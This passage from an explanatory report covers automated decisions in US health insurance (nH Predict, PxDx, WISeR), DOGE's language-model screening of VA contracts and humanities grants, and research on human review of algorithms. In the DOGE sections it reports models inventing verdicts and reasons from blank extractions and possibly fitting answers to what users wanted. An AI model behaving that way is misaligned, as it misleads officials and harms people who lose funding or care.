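HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the length nH Predict projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reports that STAT, the news outlet that first investigated the software, found that employees had been under pressure to use it to cut costs.

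For a coordinator with 50 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, a 1% margin is ten days out of a total of 1,000. If one patient's fracture heals slowly and requires ten extra days, the whole margin is used up. If a second patient also needs more time, someone else has to leave early. If the target applied to each patient separately, the margin would be less than five hours.

Coordinators can't refuse coverage, but they influence when a doctor considers refusing it. A coordinator working to this target has a reason to schedule a review just before the predicted date, and to refer a doubtful case to a doctor instead of approving another week. The doctor might then end the stay close to the predicted date without ever seeing the prediction, because that is when the case arrived. So a recommendation can have much the same effect as a decision, even if UnitedHealth's description of its doctors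 is accurate.

Data on when denials occurred could show whether this happened. If the target shaped the outcomes, denials should cluster more tightly around the predicted dates after naviHealth introduced it than before.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, was hospitalized in May 2022 with a broken leg and ankle. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover the care he received after the denial and that appeals were made on his behalf, but it denies nearly all of the other allegations.

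The company has not changed its public position since the families sued. A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News that the tool was "a guide" to help inform providers about the care a patient might need, and that coverage decisions were based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*).

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. Two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the families can try to prove that software made them instead. The Amsterdam dispute over what Uber's risk team had contributed was similar, but here the families have the burden of proof.

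UnitedHealth then tried to limit the evidence it had to disclose at first to the named patients' cases, and the court refused. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told the company to hand over documents on several matters:

- how nH Predict works, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement
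- the savings that UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth
- how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors
- how the company's internal AI Review Board supervised the software

These documents should show whether the 1% target existed and how managers enforced it. But Elkins did not order UnitedHealth to produce the software's data, rules or source code, because she was not persuaded they were relevant to the contract claims. So even if the families win, the court may conclude that software took the place of doctors without learning how often the software was wrong. Elkins also left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

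By mid-September 2026, no court had ruled on that question or allowed the families to represent other patients, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. Elkins had given the families until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may slip, because on 1 September she extended one of the families' deadlines and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest. A separate class action against Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, alleges nearly identical facts.

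### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The families allege that UnitedHealth reversed about 90% of the denials that patients appealed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Many headlines about the case report the 90% as nH Predict's error rate, but it is an alleged reversal rate for appealed denials. Out of 10,000 denials, the alleged rates would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. They don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

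Nor are the 20 a representative sample, any more than the people who sought reviews of Australia's aged-care results were.

HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers nationwide denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, and the insurers overturned more than 80% of those appealed. That comes to about 384,000 appeals and at least 307,000 reversals, so insurers reversed roughly 10% of all denials.

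Let $a$ be the share of denials that people appeal, $r$ the reversal rate and $u$ the unknown share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of all denials that were wrong is

$$E = a\,r + (1-a)\,u$$

With $a = 0.12$ and $r = 0.80$, the result depends almost entirely on $u$:

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All denials that were wrong |
|---|---|
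| 0% | 10% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 80% | 80% |

The 80% reversal rate equals the error rate only in the last row, where people who didn't appeal had cases as strong as those who did. The error rate could be lower than even the 10% in the first row, because a doctor may send in a missing scan with the appeal, and the first refusal may have been reasonable without it. Insurers can also uphold denials that were wrong, and the reversal rate doesn't count those errors.

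The totals do not measure how often insurers used algorithms to deny care. They cover every insurer and many kinds of treatment, and staff may have made most of these denials without predictive software.

### Why wrongful denials stay cheap

Because few people appeal, the error rate is hard to know and insurers avoid much of the cost of their errors. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 people care worth US$10,000 each. If 12 appeal and all win, it pays US$120,000 instead of US$1 million. It keeps US$880,000, minus the cost of handling the appeals.

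To remove that gain, a regulator could fine the insurer for each denial it reverses. If $C$ is the cost of the care, the fine would have to be at least

$$F = \frac{1-a}{a}\,C$$

which is about US$73,000 in the example. At the appeal rate of 0.2% that the families allege, it would be nearly US$5 million. An insurer that merely has to pay for the care it should have covered in the first place has little financial reason to avoid the error.

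Insurers have some financial reasons to avoid wrongful denials. A patient who goes home too early may fall and need another hospital stay, which the same insurer has to cover, and dissatisfied members can change plans. It is unclear how much this reduces an insurer's gain from a wrongful denial. UnitedHealth denies the families' accusation that it deliberately relies on patients' reluctance to appeal.

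For the patient, a reversal may come too late. The families named in the case paid about US$220,000 themselves, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

### Separating the software from the company

In June 2026 the inspector general of the federal health department issued two reports on requests that 19 Medicare Advantage companies received in June 2024. One of them, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. naviHealth processed half of these requests and denied 14% of those it processed, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. When people appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97%.

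The inspectors concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed. Across all 19 companies, people appealed 18% of nursing facility denials and won 95% of those appeals, so the insurers reversed at least 17% of these denials, a higher share than in the national totals for 2023.

The 97% figure does not independently confirm the families' 90%, because the inspectors counted requests for admission, whereas Lokken's insurer ended a stay that had already begun. UnitedHealth also says that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, more than a year before the month the inspectors studied. If that is true, the 97% comes from requests that naviHealth handled without the software.

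The second report, on more intensive care, adds another comparison. The table combines figures from two trade publications, Becker's (*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*) and Healthcare Dive.

| Facility | Denied by naviHealth | Appealed, all companies | Reversed on appeal, all companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 14% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 68% | about a third | 43% |
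| Long-term acute care hospital | 73% | about a third | 36% |

UnitedHealth says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for the last two kinds of facility, and Elkins accepted this because the families offered no evidence against it. The company also says that by then coordinators had stopped using it for any admission requests. If so, nH Predict wasn't used in any of naviHealth's denials in the table, and the high denial rates for admission had other causes. The software could still have cut short stays already under way, as Lokken's family alleges.

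As Elkins noted in her March order, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This is the best available evidence of a change, but a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the software's effect because UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's software, staff and review procedures together.

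Reversal rates are no better for comparing insurers. For inpatient rehabilitation they ranged from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals. A low rate can mean that an insurer's first decisions were sound or that it upholds bad ones on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing facility denials that people appealed, so its denials mainly stopped people who didn't appeal.

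The inspectors recommended that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of care and the contractor involved. To isolate the effect of software, CMS would also need to know whether a program made a recommendation and whether the reviewer followed it.

### Cigna's PxDx

The case against Cigna concerns doctors who did sign the denials. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's summary of the complaint, a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors reject claims in batches, at about one a second. An investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, cited by CBS News, found that the doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months. At a second each, that is about 83 hours of work in total.

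Nobody can read a patient's file in a second. If the allegation is true, the review was clearly nominal, and a rule that required only a doctor's signature would not have prevented it.

Cigna responded in 2023 that PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI. It said the system matches billing codes for common, relatively cheap tests and treatments so that it can pay doctors faster. The company also said that the check takes place after treatment and so does not deny anyone care. On that account, PxDx applies a written rule, and checking whether two codes match may not require much medical judgement. But a patient whose claim fails the check can still receive a bill, and a doctor who looked at the record might find a good reason for the test.

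Patients suing Cigna over automated denials asked a federal court in California on 30 October to let them represent three million members, Hoff reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Cigna has until 23 December to oppose the request, and the patients have until 24 February 2027 to reply (U.S. District Court, *Minute Order*, 2026).

### WISeR: paying contractors from the savings

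Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval in advance. In 2023 it reviewed fewer than 400,000 requests, about one for every hundred patients, while Medicare Advantage insurers reviewed nearly 50 million. On 1 January 2026 CMS began a pilot in six states called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR). Six private companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery. If a provider doesn't ask for approval first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

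A human clinician must review every denial, and no denial can rest solely on the software's output, according to Parsons Behle's *In 2026, Medicare Gets WISeR About Dealing with Waste, Fraud and Abuse*.

The companies' pay has caused more controversy. For claims reviewed before payment, CMS takes the amount Medicare would have paid for the denied service, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. In a letter quoted by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance professionals, the American Hospital Association says the companies receive 10 to 20% of the savings and calls this a "perverse incentive to deny care". Hospitals also have a financial interest, since they lose income when Medicare refuses a claim.

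At a rate of 15%, ignoring the discount and the adjustment, a company earns US$1,500 for denying a US$10,000 claim and nothing for approving it. CMS argues that companies still have an incentive to get the answer right the first time, and DLA Piper (2026) reports that CMS will monitor denials and cut payments if it finds deficiencies. Whether that works depends on the size of the cut and the chance of detection. If poor accuracy cost a company 1% of a US$1 million payment, it could earn back the lost US$10,000 by wrongly denying seven US$10,000 claims. CMS could detect more errors by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of denials.

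Within months, members of Congress raised concerns about the pilot in a letter to the head of CMS on 22 June 2026 (Office of Rep. DelBene 2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS ordered one of the six companies to take corrective action at about the same time. The order suggests that CMS monitors the companies, but it doesn't show how many patients they wrongly refused.

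The pilot may also save less than its name suggests. KFF, a health policy research organisation, expects a modest effect in the first year (*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*). Skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services involved, and that spending has grown largely because their average price rose. Reviewing individual patients does little to change that price. Congress might end the pilot early, since a determination by its audit office, the GAO, has opened the way to a repeal (Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*).

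### State laws that require a clinician

Some states now require a clinician to make the final decision to deny care. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Arizona has passed a similar law that requires a medical director to review such a denial individually before the insurer issues it.

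These laws would stop an insurer from letting software refuse care by itself. They would do less about the practices alleged in the two lawsuits, because Cigna's doctors signed the denials and UnitedHealth says its doctors decide every one. Arizona's requirement of individual review addresses those practices more directly, but a regulator would still have to check how long doctors spent on each case and how often they disagreed with the software. Researchers have also tested in experiments how well reviewers catch errors even when they have enough time.

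State laws may not help Medicare Advantage members, because federal Medicare law overrides most state rules for these plans. Tunheim dismissed most of the claims by Lokken's family and the other plaintiffs for this reason.

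## Language models in government decisions: US contract and grant cancellations

nH Predict makes one kind of estimate from one kind of record. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, is far less specialised. An official can describe in ordinary words what to look for, paste in almost any document, and get back a verdict with a reason attached. In the spring of 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an American cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk, used language models this way to pick out health contracts and humanities grants for cancellation.

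### A written instruction and an unwritten rule

An official who wants to find grants on a disfavoured subject can search the grant descriptions for a list of words, such as "immigrant". Anyone who has the list can work out which grants it will catch. The official can instead ask a language model whether each description relates to the subject. That question doesn't define "relates", so patterns from the model's training in effect determine what it means in each case. The decision-making is therefore emergent, even though a person wrote the instruction.

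The rule can also change while the instruction stays the same if the supplier updates the model. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that such an update can amount to amending the rule, and that the agency should then have to follow a new legal procedure.

An agency can start using a language model the same afternoon an official writes the instruction, without gathering past cases or knowing the error rate. Amsterdam trained its fraud model on past investigations, which at least gave the city cases to test it against.

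A language model's explanation of its verdict may also be unreliable. The model writes it like any other text, by continuing from the words before it. If the instruction demands "yes" or "no" first, the model writes the explanation to follow a verdict it has already given. Some models work through a problem before they answer, but that doesn't guarantee that the stated reason produced the verdict. An agency that passed such an explanation on to the person affected would probably not meet Europe's duty to explain the procedure it actually used.

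### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics for military veterans. In February 2025 a presidential order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The VA had about 76,000 contracts. At 20 minutes each, reading them all would have taken about 25,000 hours, which is a month of full-time work for nearly 160 people.

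Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE software engineer with no experience of government or health care, started on 17 March and had a first version of a contract review tool the next day. He used the label "MUNCHABLE" for contracts that the VA could do without. The newsroom ProPublica obtained his code and the contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts, who all called the code flawed.

The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable". In both steps it received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica equates this to about 2,500 words, though ordinary English prose of that length has fewer than 2,000. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

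He instructed the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves, along with "soft services" and anything concerning diversity programmes. In a separate analysis, ProPublica found that the instructions left key terms undefined, including "core medical/benefits". The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable, but the instructions included no prices for comparison. DOGE staff revised the instructions after seeing earlier results, but every clarification prompted by a past error dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag, not those it had flagged wrongly, so the revisions could only make the tool flag more contracts.

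The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including some for internet services at VA offices, which it described as "multiple layers removed" from clinical care. It flagged more than 500 because staff could supposedly take over the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs.

The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at US$34 million each, or about US$37 billion in total, though some were worth as little as US$35,000. Some errors arose because the model had an outdated version of the contract, and others because it picked an irrelevant number from the page. The correct values were available in a public database, and sorting the list by value would have shown the same figure repeated about 1,100 times.

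The model's stated reason for a decision could depend little on the document. For one contract, it entered "not found" in every field but still judged the contract munchable, "assuming the contract is for administrative or related support services". The contract actually paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. Lavingia could have discovered this weakness beforehand by testing whether the model flagged a few blank documents.

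Lavingia said he had passed his list to VA employees, who corrected the inaccurate values in it, and that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before any cancellation.

Employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. In a round of DOGE cuts before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract, and an email limited their justification to 255 characters. It is unclear whether they faced similar limits when they reviewed his list. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later doubted that anyone had done the work needed to show that the cancelled contracts were wasteful (ProPublica).

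By June 2025 ProPublica had identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled. One paid for the maintenance of a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, and another for tools to measure and improve nursing care. Two dozen is a minimum, because the VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts but gave Congress no details. The VA might have cancelled some of the flagged contracts without the tool, so the evidence of what the tool caused is weak, although the available code is strong evidence that it was bad.

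### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. In early April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over US$100 million. Scholarly associations, authors and grant holders sued. The court's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes in detail how DOGE chose the grants.

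President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants concerned with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term for efforts to include groups that have faced disadvantage and treat them fairly. NEH staff first rated grants from the Biden years by how closely they related to DEI and similar themes. Two DOGE employees in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over, though neither had experience awarding grants. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

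Fox next gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant that NEH staff had rated as unrelated to these themes and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He required a factual answer of fewer than 120 characters that began with "Yes" or "No". He did not define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

The words "at all" set a very low bar, as these results show:

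| Project | Reason ChatGPT gave for calling it DEI |
|---|---|
| Restoring the oldest building in Albany, New York | It celebrates the culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| An exhibition on whaling, with a whale skeleton | It creates an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city rules | A summary of the project, followed by "#DEI" |
| A university course in medical humanities | It enhances the well-being of students |

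McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have generated reasons to fit what it inferred the users wanted. Nobody appears to have tested that, and the wording of the question alone could explain many of the answers. ChatGPT also evidently answered "No" to some descriptions, since the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, asked DOGE to spare grants whose entries made clear they had no DEI component. McMahon chose her examples to illustrate a point, so they don't give an error rate, and one would be hard to calculate without a definition of DEI.

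**How much ChatGPT's answers mattered.** DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists to cancel and spared about 40 from the Biden years. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had been flagged as DEI. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, which gives this breakdown:

| | Cancelled | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as DEI | 1,057 | 0 |
| Not flagged | about 420 | about 40 |

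DOGE also cancelled roughly nine in ten of the grants that ChatGPT did not flag, so many of the flagged grants would probably have been cancelled anyway. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the NEH staff's ratings, so the 1,057 did not all depend on ChatGPT. Ascher (2026) therefore overstates ChatGPT's role in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* by saying that DOGE adopted the outputs as the basis for terminating more than 1,400 grants.

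The letters to grant holders cited changed priorities, failure to comply with the grant's terms and a presidential order to shrink the bureaucracy. They did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. McDonald later testified that the aim had been "a clean slate" after the Biden administration. The letters thus left out the reason the spreadsheet gave for flagging each grant, and grant holders could not dispute that reason without knowing it existed.

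By law, the NEH's chairman makes the final decision on grants. But DOGE staff typed McDonald's signature on the letters, and he did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. He asked Fox to spare some grants but conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that any judgement about viewpoints came from ChatGPT, and that Fox had used it only to bring out a grant's context. On 7 May 2026 McMahon rejected this argument, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. The government could not name a case in which Fox had reviewed a DEI rationale, disagreed with it and kept the grant.

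The government also argued that it need not pay for every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but she held that cancelling existing grants because of their perceived viewpoint violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She also found unlawful discrimination, because hundreds of the rationales rested only on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. One read, "The book explores a Black-led project." Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid such grounds. Finally, she held that Congress had given DOGE no power over these grants.

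The government had to withdraw the cancellation letters, but according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* (2026), the order did not require it to pay immediately. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

In a related case, University of California researchers challenged grant cancellations, saying that agencies had used keyword searches. An appeals court found that those cancellations, too, probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court later declined to hear the government's appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*. The government had argued that it may favour certain viewpoints when it funds speech, and Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in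 Bid to End 'DEI' Grants* notes that the refusal leaves questions open. Still, both courts objected to the government's purpose, which was the same whether officials used a word list or ChatGPT.

### Decisions about individuals

Some of the humanities grants supported one person's work, so this case is also the best-documented example here of a language model contributing to decisions about individuals. Katalin Balog, a philosopher writing a book on consciousness, lost the rest of a US$60,000 fellowship partway through the year. She says the grant had required her to take leave from her teaching job. But it isn't clear from the ruling whether ChatGPT flagged her project, so the evidence of its role is strong for the process as a whole but weaker for any one person.

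Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications so officers can decide faster. Lawyers have complained of generic refusals that seem unconnected to the applicant's evidence. The department says Chinook runs on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. A separate program sorts visitor visa applications by risk. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared the official assessment of that program with applicants' discussions on Reddit, and found that applicants inferred the likely criteria from one another's experiences. The paper describes neither tool as a language model, so the refusals' generic wording is not evidence that a language model wrote them.

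The VA has considered automating more decisions about veterans. It receives over two million disability claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. In a March 2025 email to DOGE, a senior official said that a small pilot had processed 3% of recent claims within 30 days. The official hoped to raise that share to 30% or more with "AI and other automation", a plan that doesn't specify a language model.

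### What language models change

Governments used software to carry out political choices long before language models existed. Australian ministers wanted savings from welfare debts, and the Trump administration wanted to end grants it disliked. In both cases, officials chose the goal, ignored objections and sent the debt notices or termination letters.

Language models have made decision systems easier to build. In two days, Lavingia built a tool for judging tens of thousands of contracts, without labelled examples or knowledge of the field. Errors are also harder to trace than in Robodebt, where anyone with the averaging formula could reproduce the wrong debts. Finding the wrong contract values meant comparing the model's figures with the actual contracts or a reliable database. A language model also gives a reason for every case, where a fraud score leaves the reviewer to find one. These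 reasons can make it look as though somebody has read the file.

Written instructions can also help people who challenge a decision. Ascher points out that the exchanges with ChatGPT exposed the government's motive with a bluntness extremely rare in constitutional cases. An official who skims a file and dislikes the subject leaves no such record. Caputo argues that AI could make government easier to inspect if courts and the public used it to examine large files, and if agencies documented each system's purpose, testing and versions.

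Outsiders may not see the records of a decision until long after it takes effect. In the humanities case, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI. It produced about 3,700 more in January 2026, after Judge McMahon ordered it to. The use of ChatGPT did not appear in the court record until then, nine months after the grant holders lost their funding.

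## Do human deciders and human reviewers do better?

The US Department of Veterans Affairs, UnitedHealth and Britain's benefits department have all answered criticism of their software by saying that people make the final decisions. That answer assumes that people decide better than software and that a person who checks the software will catch its mistakes. Either assumption can be true without the other. An official who makes more mistakes than a program may still catch many of the program's mistakes if the two tend to go wrong in different cases. An official who decides well alone may stop looking closely once the software has given an answer.

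### How often officials are wrong

In Britain, officials decide who gets Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of a disability or long-term illness. Claimants who appeal often win. Tribunals decided about 20,000 social security appeals at a hearing between April and June 2026 and ruled for the claimant in 60% of them, according to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The rate was 67% for PIP, 59% for Disability Living Allowance, 46% for Employment and Support Allowance and 45% for Universal Credit.

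Reviewers changed the result in 59% of the Australian aged-care cases they decided on their merits, almost the same share. A high reversal rate therefore doesn't show that software caused the errors.

Tribunals overturn only about 3% of all initial PIP decisions, because most claimants never get as far as a hearing. The overturn rate on appeal therefore isn't an error rate for officials, just as it wasn't for American insurers. The department concedes before the hearing in 19% of appeals against initial decisions, and in 45% of appeals against its reviews of existing awards. Correction is also slow, since the average case was 37 weeks old when the tribunal closed it.

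To find out whether software would do better, researchers need both to judge the same cases, and they need to know the right answers.

### Judges and bail

The best-known attempt to answer this question looks at American judges, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial or send them home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on arrests in New York City to predict which defendants would miss court or commit another crime. They estimated that by releasing defendants with the lowest predicted risk first, the city could have jailed far fewer people with no increase in crime, or reduced crime without jailing more people.

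Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers made use of the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100 similar ones. The model picks ten more to jail from the lenient judge's 90, whose later behaviour is on record. If the remaining 80 commit fewer crimes than the 80 whom the strict judge released, the model chose better than the strict judge.

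This was a simulation of replacing judges, and the gains were much smaller when real judges received risk scores. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that scores influenced sentences in Virginia but that neither imprisonment nor reoffending clearly fell, partly because judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high-risk. That may have been a mistake, or judges may reasonably have thought a 19-year-old less to blame. In Kentucky, Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges overrode recommendations of lenient bail terms more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they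 overrode it, although a minority did better.

### A trial in child protection

A randomised trial in Colorado gives better evidence, because it measured what happened to children when social workers could see a score and when they could not. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022.

Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers read the new reports and chose which families to investigate, roughly 30% of them. For a randomly chosen group of households, the team could also look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the agency was to take the child into foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14% and a score of 20 meant 48%. The developers had trained the model on about 500,000 past records, mostly of families'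 earlier contact with the agency, and left out race and ethnicity. They also left out the new allegation, so the team always had information that the model did not use. Using the score was voluntary, but teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then counted hospital visits of kinds associated with abuse and neglect. The main results were:

- Hospital admissions with an injury fell by 21%, from 16.6 to 13.2 per 100 children. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about seven fewer admissions to slightly more than before, so chance could explain the fall (p = 0.068).
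- A combined index of six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance but not the way of combining them.
- The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell by 60%. This was the clearest result statistically, but the researchers had not registered that test beforehand.

When teams had no score, Black, Hispanic and low-income children, and girls, had more of these hospital visits than other children. With the score, the gaps shrank by an estimated 50 to 80%, but none of those reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which the authors traced to an error in how a software command handled their data.

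The score also seems to have reduced needless investigations of Black families. Without it, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk scores at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. The size of the change is very uncertain because the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23.

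Oddly, teams did not investigate high-scoring children any more often than before. They investigated the same number of families but chose different ones. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the cases teams chose with the score and 6% of those chosen without it. With the score, teams also mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family more often in their notes. The score most likely helped by summing up years of records in a single number, which left teams more time to think about the new allegation.

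### Criticisms of child-protection scores

The model predicts whether the agency will remove a child to foster care, and it learns mainly from earlier contact with the agency. A family whose neighbours often report it will build up a record even if every report is unfounded. The record raises the family's score, and a high score can prompt another investigation, which is added to the record. This loop had little chance to operate in Colorado because teams did not investigate high-scoring families more often. It would matter more under a rule like the one in Pittsburgh, where a score above a threshold triggers an investigation by default.

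Leaving out race doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason that leaving out nationality didn't in Amsterdam. Grimon and Mills calculated that if the agency had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than social workers did on their own. Oregon dropped its child-protection tool in 2022 amid concerns about such bias.

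The Colorado model is also hard for outsiders to check. The developers published the full list of candidate inputs, but which ones the model uses is secret under an agreement with the county, and teams never learned why a particular score was high. The trial is part of a research programme that one of the tool's developers co-leads. It was pre-registered and used hospital data from outside the agency, which makes it more trustworthy, but an independent replication would still be useful.

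The paper claims that people using an algorithm's score make better decisions than the score would alone. No group of families had their cases decided by the score alone, because state law requires some investigations whatever the score, so the paper estimates how the score would have performed, using assumptions that favour the algorithm. On children's health, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence for the claim is stronger on fairness, where people prevented some of the extra investigations that the score alone would have produced.

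### Reviewing a system that discriminates

The Colorado score was reasonably accurate, but reviewers matter most when the software is wrong. Two large experiments tested what people do when software gives them biased recommendations.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment for which the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and said whom they would hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

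One group decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser degree, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans when they decided alone. The preference for women disappeared when they used the fair model. When they used the generic model, they discriminated against women, and Italian applicants lost out as well. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one.

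Yet participants did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias. Most participants would have earned more by following the model every time. They ignored much of its useful advice, but their choices still reflected its bias, because even a weak influence changes the totals when it always goes in the same direction. In a summary of the experiment, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

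The participants' own prejudices influenced their choices too, but about equally in all three groups. The generic model added its bias to theirs.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer obedience. They gave 528 American adults, recruited online, four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, to check that participants were paying attention. The "AI" was simulated. Its moderate bias copied what the researchers had measured when real language models ranked CVs, and its severe bias recommended candidates of one race only. Because participants had to choose three people, at least two of them normally came from the same group. The table shows how often that group was white, for well-paid jobs:

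| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants who chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
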